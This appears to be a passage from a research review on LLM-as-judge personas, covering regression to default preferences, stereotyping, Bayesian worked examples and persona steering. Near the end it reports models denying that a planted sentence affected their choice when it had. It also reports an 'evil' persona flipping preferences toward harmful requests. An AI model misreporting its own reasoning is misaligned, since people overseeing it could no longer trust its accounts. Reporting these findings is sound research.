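Brown and colleagues argue that personas aren't worth the risk of stereotyping, because the default gaps leave so little to correct. They are right about the benefits, since even a perfect persona can't reduce the gap by much if a judge is already nearly as close to one group as to another. But a small gap doesn't limit the possible harm. On offensiveness, Occhipinti and colleagues found a loss for Black raters about three times the size of the original gap. The two studies are therefore compatible, and together they weaken the case for personas more than either does alone.

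The evidence for that loss is narrower than the number of studies suggests, because all the results on offensiveness come from the same POPQUORN ratings. Brown and colleagues report that 262 people supplied these ratings and 65 of them were not White, so fewer than 65 were Black. Occhipinti and colleagues resampled the raters and judges and got a 95% interval of −0.132 to −0.051 for the Black woman persona. But many texts have only one Black rater, and resampling a single person always returns the same rating, so the interval understates how much the result might change with other raters.

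The intimacy ratings come from a separate dataset, so they are an independent check. The judges again moved away from Black raters on intimacy, but the loss was only about a quarter as large as on offensiveness.

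## Would a perfect judge also lean toward the majority?

A perfect judge would often lean toward the majority too. "Perfect" here means that the judge has accurate figures for how common each preference is among real people who fit the persona, but no other information about the person. When a persona contains little information about a question, the majority's answer is the best single guess, even though it is wrong for everyone in the minority. A real judge is flawed only if it does worse than a perfect one, for example because it starts from a default that most people don't share.

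### A worked example

Suppose that 70 of 100 users prefer response A and 30 prefer response B. The persona prompt mentions one trait, which 40% of the B users and 20% of the A users have. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

odds of B given the trait = starting odds of B × (share of B users with the trait ÷ share of A users with the trait)

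The trait doubles the odds of B from 30 to 70 to 60 to 70, a probability of 46%. Counting users gives the same answer, since 12 B users and 14 A users have the trait, and 12/26 is 46%. Among users without the trait, the probability of B is 18/74, or 24%. Both probabilities are below 50%, so the best guess is A for everyone, even though the trait is real evidence for B. That guess is right for all 70 A users and wrong for all 30 B users.

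Now suppose that 50% of the B users have the trait. The chance of B given the trait becomes 15/29, or 52%, so the perfect judge predicts B for everyone who has it. It is right about half of the B users and 80% of the A users. Overall accuracy rises only from 70% to 71%, because the judge gets 15 more B users right but 14 more A users wrong.

A real judge may start from odds that differ from the true ones. If its default gives A a 90% chance, the odds of B start at 1 to 9. The same trait multiplies those odds by 2.5, which raises the probability of B to only 22%, so the judge chooses A for everyone and is again wrong about every B user. To change the verdict, a trait would have to be more than nine times as common among B users as among A users, compared with about 2.3 times from the true starting point. The extra leaning is the judge's error, since nothing about these users justifies a 90%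 default.

A judge can also start with the correct odds but give the evidence too little weight. The table compares four judges, using the trait that 50% of B users and 20% of A users have. The last judge underweights the evidence by multiplying the odds by only the square root of the correct factor. Squared error is the average of (predicted chance of B − actual choice)², where the actual choice is 1 for B and 0 for A.

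| Judge | Chance of B with trait | Chance of B without trait | A users right | B users right | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 52% | 21% | 56 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 0.191 |
| Right start, ignores the trait | 30% | 30% | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 0.210 |
| 90% default for A, reads the trait correctly | 22% | 6% | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 0.232 |
| Right start, underweights the trait | 40% | 25% | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 0.196 |

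### What a forced choice hides

Three of these judges choose A for everyone, so distinguishing them requires recording their probabilities as well as their verdicts. The judge with the 90% default has a larger squared error than the judge that ignores the trait, even though it interprets the trait correctly. But its error is easy to correct by multiplying its odds by 27/7, the ratio of the true starting odds to its own, which changes 22% to 52%.

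Probabilities also preserve information about the minority. The perfect judge's estimates imply 15 B users among the 29 people with the trait and 15 among the other 71, for the correct total of 30. A developer who wants simulated users to reproduce that total could have the judge choose at random in proportion to its probabilities. But then only about 62% of its verdicts would match the person's own, compared with 71% if it always chose the more likely option.

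Developers also need probabilities when some mistakes matter more than others. In the first version of the example, the trait raises the chance of B to 46%. If misjudging a B user does twice as much harm as misjudging an A user, the judge should choose B whenever the chance of B exceeds one-third. It would then choose B for users with the trait, and twelve B users would get the right verdict instead of none.

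Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured separately how well models estimate a probability and how well they act on it. They gave the models labeled examples from which one could calculate the true probability, and told them the loss from each kind of mistake. When the examples had at most one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors that led to losses, as long as they could reason before answering. With three or five features, the models did incur losses, mainly because their probabilities were wrong. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 chose badly even in the simplest cases.

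Current models can therefore do the arithmetic in the worked example. But a persona-conditioned judge usually gets no such examples, so it has to rely on its training to estimate how common B is and how strongly the trait predicts it.

A model can also infer more than its verdict shows. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) used models' internal activations to estimate what the models had learned about simulated travelers' preferences. For a model trained on the flights that travelers really chose, these estimates contained more information than the model used in its recommendations.

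### How much a persona reveals

How far a perfect judge should lean toward the majority depends on how much the persona reveals about a person's ratings, and for many judging tasks it reveals little. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) fitted regressions to ten datasets in which people rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. Persona variables, mostly demographics but sometimes attitudes and habits, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in ratings. (The paper's text gives the lower figure as 1.4%, but its results include a dataset at 0.5%.) In the POPQUORN data, they explained 2.9% of the variation in offensiveness ratings and 1.4% in politeness ratings.

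By contrast, persona variables explained 72% of the variation in Americans' votes in the 2012 presidential election. Given a persona, a perfect judge would therefore correctly predict many votes that differ from the majority's, but few unusual ratings of Reddit comments.

For numerical ratings, the share of variation that a persona explains, *R*², determines how far the best predictions should spread:

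spread of the best predictions = √*R*² × spread of people's real ratings

If a persona explains 9% of the variation in ratings, a perfect judge's predictions should have a standard deviation only 30% as large as that of the real ratings. For someone whose rating is 40 points from the average, the typical prediction would be only about 3.6 points from the average, or 9% of that distance. A researcher who plotted the judge's shifts against individuals' own ratings would find a slope of 0.09 and might conclude that the judge had not used the persona. The slope test avoids this mistake by using the average rating of people who share a profile, which gives a perfect judge a slope of 1.

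Hu and Collier's regressions probably understate what personas reveal, because they assume that the effects of different attributes simply add up. Even so, there is a hard limit to how well a model can predict individuals from demographic profiles. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) simulated answers to a US health and nutrition survey, and the model could not distinguish between people with the same profile. Its predictions for individuals stayed poor even after calibration had removed the bias from the population estimates.

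Hu and Collier also tested whether models use the information in a persona. They took 21 questions from the 2012 election survey, paired each with a shorter and a longer persona, and compared models with a regression fitted to the respondents' answers. One of the best models, Tulu 2 DPO 70B, captured 81% of the variation that the regression could explain. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variation in answers, models often captured none of it. These models are old, but the regression results describe people, so they don't depend on the model.

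*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) analyzed two datasets with much richer personas, which included psychological measures, cognitive tests and economic preferences. A regression on these records explained 9.0% of the variation around the average answer to each question in one dataset and 15.4% in the other. Even a long record may therefore reveal little about how a person would answer a new question.

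### When the group's average is the right answer

When a judge's task is to estimate what a group thinks on average, leaning toward that average is correct. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that models can make such estimates better than people. They asked models and people to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic, then compared the estimates with ratings by members of each group. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

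Their explanation is statistical. If *k* raters' errors have variance *V* and correlate with one another at γ, then the average of their estimates has:

expected squared error = bias² + γ*V* + (1 − γ)*V*/*k*

An honest rating from one group member is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the group's view. Suppose that 30% of women would call a comment toxic. Each woman's answer counts as 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the average of five independent answers has an expected squared error of 0.042. A model that is always wrong by 20 percentage points has a squared error of 0.040, so it can be more accurate than five real raters and still be far off. With 50 raters, the human error falls to about 0.004, but asking the model again does not remove its bias.

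The models also estimated a group's view more accurately than people did, including members of that group. This makes it less surprising that people predicted strangers' survey answers only about as well as GPT-4. But the models' advantage is in estimating averages over broad groups. In a separate dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, the error of all 16 models grew as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, then to Black or Latino women with college degrees. Narrower groups aren't always harder to predict, though, as several models were more accurate for Gen Z men with no more than a high-school education than for Gen Z people in general.

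A model can also score well by estimating how toxic a comment seems to most people. To detect this, Amin and colleagues compared the real difference between two groups on each comment with the difference between the estimates for those groups. A judge that gives every group the same estimate always predicts a difference of zero. Between women and men, GPT-5.1's estimated differences correlated with the real ones at 0.34, compared with 0.27 for people estimating their own group's view, a gap that could be due to chance. Between men and non-binary people, the human correlation was 0.31, while three of the models reached only 0.05 to 0.08. Those models' estimates were accurate overall but missed most of what distinguished the smaller group.

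Reasoning before answering sometimes made the estimates worse. For a comment that included "MEN ARE TRASH", Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and estimated that 42% of them would find it toxic, but the real figure was 89%. Amin and colleagues attribute such errors to models applying a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people would respond.

### Separating justified from unjustified leaning

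An experiment has to separate the error caused by a vague persona from the error caused by the judge. Suppose Ines's persona states only that she is a Portuguese pensioner. A perfect judge would give response A a 45, the typical rating in that group, and miss her real rating of 20 by 25 points. A judge that stays at its default of 85 would miss by 65. The persona's lack of detail accounts for 25 of those points, and the judge's failure to move from its default accounts for the other 40.

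In a real experiment, nobody knows the perfect judge's answer, but a predictor trained on other people's answers can approximate it. Ahn and colleagues' data allow a rough version of this split. In one of their datasets, 2,057 people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, which shows how much of each person's departure from the average answer is stable. GPT-4.1 mini predicted the answers from the personas, and a regression trained on other people's answers showed how well the answers could be predicted from the persona records.

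| Part of the variation around the average answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Changed when the same person answered again | 39% |
| Stable, but the regression could not predict it from the records | 46% |
| The regression predicted it, but the model did not | 10% |
| The model predicted it | 5% |

No judge could predict the first 39%. The 10% is the clearest sign of a shortfall in the model, and it is twice as large as the part the model got right. The boundaries are approximate, because the regression might miss complex patterns in the records and because it used other people's answers to the same questions. But a perfect judge would also know how traits relate to answers, so this advantage is not a reason to discount the model's shortfall.

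A simpler comparison, between language models and basic statistical predictions, gives stronger evidence of a fault. A perfect judge can always fall back on the population average, so it should never do worse than that average in the long run. Ahn and colleagues predicted each person's answer using the average of the other participants' answers, and this beat the language model in all four datasets they tested, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a lookup table based on demographics predicted 58.9% of individual answers to the US General Social Survey, and a logistic regression predicted 62.2%. The best of four language models tied with the lookup table, and Llama 8B scored 49.6%. The models also did worse when the researchers scored their probabilities instead of their single best guesses.

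This fault can also occur when a model leans too little toward the average. In Ahn and colleagues' other persona dataset, GPT-4.1's predictions for a typical question spread 63% as widely as people's real answers. The predictions explained only 4.4% of the variation around the average, so by the formula above they should have spread only about 21% as widely. They therefore strayed too far from the average, and often in the wrong direction.

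A researcher can find the source of a judge's error by comparing its probabilities with and without the persona. In the worked example, the judge with the 90% default moves from 10% to 22%, which multiplies the odds by the correct factor of 2.5, so its error comes from its starting point and not from how it uses the trait. The underweighting judge moves from 30% to 40%, which multiplies the odds by only about 1.6.

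Starting points are often wrong in practice. For example, He and colleagues' unconditioned judges almost never answered "neutral", although people often did. Gupta, Corona and colleagues, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, conclude that models' errors in estimating a coin's bias come mainly from a wrong starting point. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, also found errors in updating. On a similar task, smaller models often updated too little and larger ones too much. When models inferred a movie viewer's type from ratings, better inferences did not reliably lead to better predictions of how the viewer would rate a different movie. Correcting the starting point may therefore not be enough for a judge of preferences.

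Another test is to add evidence about the person. Justified leaning should fade as a judge sees more of someone's ratings. Statisticians call the correct compromise partial pooling, which Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, describe as common in models of disagreement among annotators. In a simple case, the best estimate of a person's typical rating is:

estimate = *w* × person's average + (1 − *w*) × population average, where *w* = *n*/(*n* + σ²/τ²)

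Here *n* is the number of ratings, σ² is the variance of one person's ratings, and τ² is the variance between people's typical ratings. If σ² is four times τ², the person's own average should get a fifth of the weight after one rating and two-thirds after eight.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with simulated travelers. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then saw the traveler's choice. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, so even perfect reasoning was still wrong about one time in five. Llama 3 70B, the best of the language models, rose from 45% to 58%, while Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, close to the 33% expected by chance.

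According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. The study's travelers were as likely to prefer high prices as low ones, so no majority preference justified that assumption.

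## Does the judge stay at its default or jump to a stereotype, and why?

Judges sometimes stay too close to their default and sometimes jump to a stereotype. The instruct models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested exaggerated some differences between groups when they rated offensiveness, understated them when they rated intimacy, and got them partly backward when they rated politeness. A persona also tends to shift ratings up or down regardless of the group it names, and this shift often determines whether the persona makes the judge more accurate. Researchers have proposed several causes, but none explains all of these patterns.

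### Regression, exaggeration and the wrong direction

For each group, Occhipinti and colleagues published two averages: how far the group's real ratings lie from those of all raters, and how far the persona moves the judge's ratings from their default. Both use a scale from 0 to 1, on which one step of the original five-point scale is 0.25. These are the figures for instruct models:

| Group | Offensiveness: real | Offensiveness: judge | Intimacy: real | Intimacy: judge | Politeness: real | Politeness: judge |
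|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | +0.005 | −0.017 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.048 | +0.030 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.025 | +0.001 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.018 | −0.005 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

On offensiveness, the Black and woman personas both shift the judge toward a stereotype. The Black persona moves the judge's ratings in the right direction but about 1.5 times too far. The woman persona raises them by 0.039, although women's real ratings are almost exactly average.

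The intimacy results look more like regression to the default. The Black persona moves the judge's ratings only about 60% as far as it should, and the Asian persona barely changes them, even though Asian raters gave lower ratings than average. On politeness, Asian raters again gave the lowest ratings, but the Asian persona raises the judge's ratings.

For these five groups, the slope test gives about 1.4 for offensiveness, 0.4 for intimacy and −0.5 for politeness, where 1 would be faithful. These slopes are rough calculations from the published averages, not results from the paper. The groups overlap because the same people are counted once by race and once by gender. Black raters strongly influence the slopes because they differ most from the average. Without them, the intimacy slope falls from 0.4 to about zero.

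The paper's averages for six combinations of race and gender, such as Asian women, allow a partial check. Their slopes are about 1.0 for offensiveness, 0.4 for intimacy and −0.2 for politeness. These support the understatement on intimacy and the reversal on politeness, but the judge looks faithful on offensiveness.

The slope hides an error about gender. With a woman persona, the judges rated comments 0.03 to 0.04 more offensive than with a man persona of the same race. Real women's ratings were the same as those of men of their race, or up to 0.026 lower. The judges seem to apply a stereotype that women take more offense, which these ratings don't support. The difference the judges produced between Black and White personas does appear in the real ratings, but they exaggerated it by about a quarter.

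Regression to the default is therefore only one of several errors. The figures are averages over many models, so any single judge may not make all of these errors. They do show that regression on one task does not reliably predict what will happen on another.

### A push that has little to do with the group

Occhipinti and colleagues also looked at each combination of judge and persona separately. On offensiveness, the more a persona raised a judge's ratings, the more the judge's match with the named group fell (correlation −0.93). The correlation was almost the same among judges given the same persona (−0.92), so it does not depend on which group the persona names.

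On politeness, the relationship reversed, with a correlation of +0.75. The judges' default ratings averaged 0.38 and human ratings averaged 0.58, so nearly anything that raised the judges' ratings brought them closer to the human average. Only five of the 11 personas moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from the average.

The Asian persona, for example, raised the judge's politeness ratings by 0.029, although Asian raters gave lower ratings than other people. The shift was therefore in the opposite direction from the real group difference. It still made the judge more accurate about Asian raters, because their average was about 0.55 and the judge started near 0.38.

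The correlation of −0.93 is partly built into the measurement, because the shift and the change in match come from the same ratings. If a judge already rates comments as too offensive, any increase worsens its match. The correlation therefore does not explain why the ratings move, but it does show that a general rise or fall in the ratings affects accuracy much more than any information the judge has about a particular group.

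Occhipinti and colleagues attribute the rise in offensiveness ratings to the stereotype that members of a named group are more easily offended. They describe the shift as upward for every group, but their figures show a fall of 0.026 for the White persona and a slight fall for the man persona. The stereotype seems to apply mainly to women and to Black and Asian people.

Some of the shift in a model's judgments may come from adding any profile to the prompt, whatever its content. In Schäfer and colleagues' placebo experiment, irrelevant details moved GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings about as much as a rater's race did. Occhipinti and colleagues did not include a placebo, so their results cannot separate this effect from a stereotype.

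### What training adds

The clearest evidence about the cause comes from comparing base and instruct models. Personas improved the match with real groups in 10 of the 11 base models, by an average of 0.014, but had almost no average effect on instruct models. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the training that turns a base model into an instruct model makes personas improve the match for some groups and worsen it for others.

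The slopes complicate that conclusion. This table gives the slope and the constant push for both kinds of model, calculated from the five groups above.

| Task | Instruct slope | Instruct push | Base slope | Base push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 1.4 | +0.01 | 0.9 | −0.04 |
| Intimacy | 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.2 | −0.04 |
| Politeness | −0.5 | +0.02 | −0.5 | +0.04 |

On intimacy and politeness, the base models were no better at reproducing the differences between groups. Their advantage came from the push, which was larger and went in a helpful direction. Without a persona, they rated comments as too offensive and emails as not polite enough, and personas partly corrected both errors. This correction helps every group without requiring the model to know anything about them.

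Instruct models have less of this general error to correct. Even without a persona, they matched human raters better than base models did, by 0.077. As Occhipinti and colleagues explain, a judge can misjudge a text for everyone, or it can miss how one group differs from the others. Training reduces only the first kind of error, so the remaining error is mostly about group differences, which personas are supposed to correct but don't.

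Training seems to strengthen the stereotype on offensiveness. The base models rated comments 0.018 more offensive with the woman persona than with the man persona, and the instruct models rated them 0.043 more offensive, while real women and men differed by only 0.003. Prompt format may explain some of the gap between the base and instruct models, because the base models received the prompt as plain text and the instruct models received it in their usual chat format. The comparison also doesn't identify which stage of training is responsible.

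Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about the training stages in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, though on a different task. They use "persona" to mean an adviser's style, such as comforting or challenging, not a description of a user. They had versions of OLMo 3 7B, one of the models in the judging experiment, respond to people's personal problems. The base model gave supportive, reassuring replies 26.9% of the time. That share rose to 70.2% after training on example answers and 78.2% after training on preferences, then fell to 74.0% in the finished model.

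Most of the change therefore came from imitating example answers, before the model learned from preferences. Kumar and colleagues used a language model to classify the replies. The exact shares depend on which classifier is used, but the increase appeared with all three they tried. The result explains how a model acquires a strong default but doesn't show that the default will survive a persona prompt.

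Some evidence suggests that preference training makes models follow personas more closely but portray the people described more narrowly. Liu and colleagues asked versions of Llama 2 to write statements supporting an opinion named in the persona. Versions trained only on example answers supported it 81.1% of the time, compared with 87.8% and 90.3% for versions trained on preferences by two different methods. GPT-3.5 followed the personas best but also wrote the most uniform statements. It scored 0.19 on a measure of how much the statements for one persona differed in meaning, while the Llama-based models scored between 0.35 and 0.54.

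So a model can become easier to steer and more stereotyped at the same time. The comparison is only suggestive, because the versions were also trained on different data.

Larger models do not solve the problem, since size barely correlated with how much a persona helped. The largest gains were in the base versions of Qwen 3 8B and 14B. One of the largest losses was in the instruct version of Ministral 14B, whose match on offensiveness fell by 0.080.

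This appears to contradict Miehling and colleagues, who found that larger models were easier to steer with prompts. But their index measures movement toward an extreme rather than toward a real group's views. A larger model may be better at following that kind of instruction without being any better at predicting how Black or Asian raters judge a Reddit comment. If the model represents a group inaccurately, following the persona more closely makes its verdicts worse.

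### Defaults that leave little room

A judge may also stay near its default because the default is already extreme. Some of the six small models that Miehling and colleagues tested answered almost entirely at one end of a trait's scale before any steering. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini was so close to one extreme on openness that a prompt could hardly move it further in that direction.

The distance between a model's default and an extreme is called its steering capacity. A model whose default is 0.9 on a trait that runs from 0 to 1 can rise by only 0.1 but fall by 0.9. If prompts move it half the available distance in each direction, it rises by 0.05 or falls by 0.45. It looks nine times as resistant to moving upward, although it responds equally well to both prompts.

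A lack of room could explain most of Llama 3 8B's difficulty in moving toward the traits. By the published averages, a single steering statement in the prompt moved the model 0.22 of the full range toward the traits or 0.56 away from them. The room above a default and the room below it add up to the full range, so the two shifts together used 78% of the distance available.

IBM's Granite 7B responded weakly to the prompts. It moved only 0.05 in one direction and 0.16 in the other, or 21% of the distance available. An extreme default can't explain this, because a model with little room to move in one direction has plenty in the other.

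Extreme defaults matter for judges because instruct models concentrate their probability on a few answers, so a persona has to raise another answer from a very low probability to change the verdict, as with "neutral" in He and colleagues' experiment. This may also be why personas moved instruct models less than base models in the judging experiment. Ignoring direction, the shifts averaged 0.022 for instruct models and 0.036 for base models across the five groups and three tasks. But this concentration cannot explain why the woman persona raised offensiveness ratings when it should have left them unchanged.

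### What the model represents internally

Regression may also happen because the model always has the preferences of its standard assistant character, and a persona only changes how the model expresses them. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* tests this idea by looking at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

The researchers gave Google's Gemma 3 27B no persona and had it repeatedly choose which of two tasks it preferred. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts from the model's activations how much it favors a task. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the model's preferences at 0.87.

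They then applied the same probe to the model under other personas. Under an "evil" persona, the model's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15), but the probe's readings correlated positively with the evil persona's own preferences (0.24). If the assistant's preferences had persisted underneath, the probe should have continued to track them.

The probe's scores for harmful requests also changed with the persona. Under the assistant persona, conversations that fulfilled a harmful request scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones on the same topic. Under the evil persona, they scored 1.15 points higher. The evil persona had changed something about how the model evaluated the tasks, not only what it wrote.

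The researchers also added the probe's direction to the model's activations for the text of one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Across six personas, going from the strongest push against a task to the strongest push in its favor raised the model's chance of choosing it from about 5% to about 95%. The same direction therefore influenced the choices of quite different characters.

This is evidence against a fixed set of preferences beneath every persona, which the researchers looked for and did not find. But the default still had some effect, since a probe trained on one persona remained slightly biased toward that persona's preferences. The reversal under the evil persona was also only about a quarter as strong as the assistant's original preference, perhaps because the default still influenced it or because the evil persona has weaker preferences.

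The finding may not hold for all models. Changing the activations in the same way did not control the choices of Qwen 3.5 122B, a larger model. A probe trained on that model's standard assistant also failed to predict the preferences of a version trained to be sadistic. Several different directions in Gemma predict its preferences, so the model does not store them in a single place.

The experiment also differs from judging in that the model chose tasks for itself, and an instruction to be evil is much more vivid than a few facts about a retired bookkeeper. Still, it shows that a persona can reverse a model's preferences, so regression looks more like a weak response to a thin description than an unavoidable feature of these models.

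A model may also have the right information and fail to act on it. Kumar and colleagues trained a probe on OLMo's activations from just before the model began to reply, to predict whether a situation called for support, a challenge or practical advice. They counted the approach a human adviser had taken as correct. The probe was right 65.4% of the time, weighting the three types equally, while the model's replies took the right approach only 30.8% of the time. Always offering support would have scored 33.3%.

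The gap was widest for situations that called for a challenge. The probe identified 75% of them, but the model challenged the person constructively in only 5%. A persona-conditioned judge could fail similarly, by representing Ines's dislike of caveats and still choosing the cautious response.

However, a successful probe does not prove that the model understands the situation or uses what the probe finds. A probe given only the model's initial word representations scored 59.9%, so much of the information was available from the words themselves. Even with guidance drawn from the human reply, the model wrote a constructive challenge within six attempts in less than a quarter of the situations that called for one. A judge only has to choose an answer, so it may be easier for it to use what it represents.

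### Training on questions with one right answer

Many newer models learn to reason at length by practicing on math and programming problems whose answers a program can check. This training rewards a single correct result, so it might teach a judge to look for one correct verdict even on questions where people disagree.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models derived from it with ordinary instruct models of the same sizes. Without being given a persona, the models predicted how people had labeled hate speech, labeled emotions in online comments, and chosen the more helpful of two chatbot responses. In one version of the test, the models stated what percentage of people would choose a label. In the other, they named the most likely label ten times, and the researchers counted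 the answers.

On items where people were sharply divided, the reasoning models' stated percentages were closer to the truth in only 18% of comparisons with instruct models. On a random sample, which included many items that people agreed on, they were closer in 62%. The reasoning models were therefore weaker specifically on contested items, where a person's own view matters most.

The evidence is mixed on whether such training favors the majority label. Reasoning models were better at identifying the majority label in 62.5% of comparisons when they named a label repeatedly, but in only 36% when they stated a percentage. They seem to do better when the question has a single answer, such as which label is most common, than when it asks for a proportion.

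Ordinary instruct models gave better estimates on contested items in 70% of comparisons when they reasoned step by step before answering, so reasoning itself was not the problem. Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which the largest reasoning model and its instruct counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's response focused on the labeling instructions and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the instruct model's response took into account how people's backgrounds might differ. Amin and colleagues' models made a similar mistake with toxicity.

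These results are weaker evidence about training than they appear, because the four smaller reasoning models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers rather than by practicing on checkable problems themselves. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

### Do defaults predict how a model will move?

Liu and colleagues found that a model's survey answers without a persona explained only 1.8% of the variation in how reliably the model, when given a persona, wrote in support of an opinion (*R*² = 0.018). If a strong default were the main reason that models ignore personas, the answers without a persona would predict the responses with one much better.

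That result is weaker evidence against the idea than it seems, because the models supported the stated opinion most of the time, which left little variation to explain. A judge usually has to infer opinions instead of repeating them, so its default has more room to influence the verdict. Writing in favor of an opinion is also a different task from choosing an answer, and a default in one may not carry over to the other.

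*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) measured both on the same task. Models from five families chose between two options, first with no added text, then with a sentence favoring one option, then with a matching sentence favoring the other. Some choices were about which of two groups of people to save from death. Others came from BBQ, a test of social bias that asks, for instance, whether a grandmother or her grandson was uncomfortable using a phone when the text doesn't say who. The rest came from DailyDilemmas, which covers everyday moral conflicts.

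The added text changed the models' choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, so their defaults were far from fixed. To find out whether a model was easier to push one way than the other, the researchers calculated:

asymmetry = *s*(B) − *s*(A)

Here *s*(A) is how much a sentence favoring A raises the log-odds of choosing A, and *s*(B) is the same for B. Across 1,498 conditions, the strength of the default explained about 16% of the variation in the size of the asymmetry, and only 7% to 12% within each set of questions.

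This result differs from the idea that extreme defaults leave little room for change partly because it is measured in log-odds. Suppose a model chooses A 90% of the time by default. A prompt that raises the log-odds of A by 1 increases this to 96%, and one that lowers them by 1 reduces it to 77%. The two effects are equal in log-odds, so the asymmetry is zero, even though the rate rises by 6 percentage points and falls by 13. An extreme default limits how many verdicts can change in one direction, even if the model responds equally to both prompts in log-odds.

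On BBQ, models with stronger defaults were generally easier to push away from them (correlation −0.37), so a strong default does not always pull a model back. For example, the models linked negative traits to the poorer person 68% of the time. Text favoring the richer person as the answer reduced this to 49%, while text favoring the poorer person raised it only to 71%. When the models chose whom to save, those with stronger defaults were generally easier to push further toward them (correlation +0.26). The paper's other analyses of those choices and of DailyDilemmas found no clear relationship, so the BBQ result is the most dependable.

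One prompt closely resembled a persona, telling the model that it was a member of one of the groups, such as an elderly person. This prompt was among the most effective when the models chose whom to save, with a significant effect in 80% of cases, but it was the weakest on BBQ, with a significant effect in 25%. An elderly person has an obvious reason to favor saving the elderly, but being elderly is little help in guessing who had trouble with a phone. The effect of a persona can therefore depend on whether the model connects it to the question.

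A model with a balanced default can still respond one-sidedly to a persona, so the default alone may not predict its choices. Without reasoning, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast showed no significant preference between saving men and saving women. Telling it that it was male changed nothing, but telling it that it was female led it to save the women 99% of the time.

Defaults were more useful for predicting when a prompt would backfire. When the models chose whom to save, 26% of the significant effects of prompts that opposed the model's default went in the opposite direction from the one intended, compared with 13% for prompts that supported the default. A persona whose views differ from the model's may therefore push the verdict further from the person it describes. Asking the model would not reliably reveal the problem. In 78% of the backfires that Blandfort and colleagues followed up, the model correctly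 identified the sentence meant to influence it but denied that the sentence had affected its choice.

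## What makes a judge follow the person instead?

The most reliable remedy is to tell the judge what the person wants. A judge given a person's own criteria for a question applies them almost without error, while one that has to infer them from past behavior usually gains only a few points. Training can also make a judge more accurate for people with uncommon preferences, with little loss of accuracy for everyone else, although the best evidence for this comes from simulated users. Certainty thresholds don't help the judge follow the person, since they only discard doubtful verdicts.

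### Stating the person's criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions from an existing dataset, each from a different user. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of about five things the user wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one to follow the rubric and one to avoid it. The judge had to pick the answer that followed the rubric.

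Gemini 3 Flash was also the most accurate of the 22 models that judged the answers without the rubric. Ma and colleagues then gave it the rubric and some of the user's past questions. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the minimum share of its earlier errors that the added information corrected.

| Topic | Without the rubric | With the rubric | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
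| Art and entertainment | 72.4% | 97.8% | At least 92% |
| Lifestyle and personal development | 75.9% | 99.1% | At least 96% |
| Society and culture | 75.5% | 98.6% | At least 94% |

The errors in the first column come from cases where the judge's default preference didn't match the user's, so the rubric almost eliminated regression to the default. The paper doesn't report how common each user's criteria are, so it can't show whether a judge applies rare criteria as readily as common ones.

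### Personalization or instruction-following?

In another check, Qwen2.5-32B scored every answer against the rubric, and its preference matched that of human annotators on 97.5% of pairs. The annotators were not the users. They graded the answers against the same rubric and preferred the answer written to follow it in 2,827 of the 2,830 pairs. The 97.5% agreement therefore shows that the judge could tell which answer followed a list of instructions, but it is not strong evidence of personalization.

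The pairs also made this easy because the two answers differed so clearly in how well they followed the rubric. The researchers had answers rewritten when annotators found them unsatisfactory, which affected 156 questions in the first round and 26 in the second. On a five-point scale for following the rubric, the finished answers averaged about 4.9 if they were meant to follow it and about 1.5 if they were not. Ordinary answers rarely differ this much. One might cover three of a user's five points clearly while the other covers four of them badly, and a judge couldn't tell from the rubric which the user would prefer.

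When a user has stated their criteria, it may not matter whether this counts as personalization. If Ines writes that she dislikes caveats and the judge penalizes them, she gets the verdict she wanted. It matters when she hasn't said what she wants from a particular answer and the judge has to infer it.

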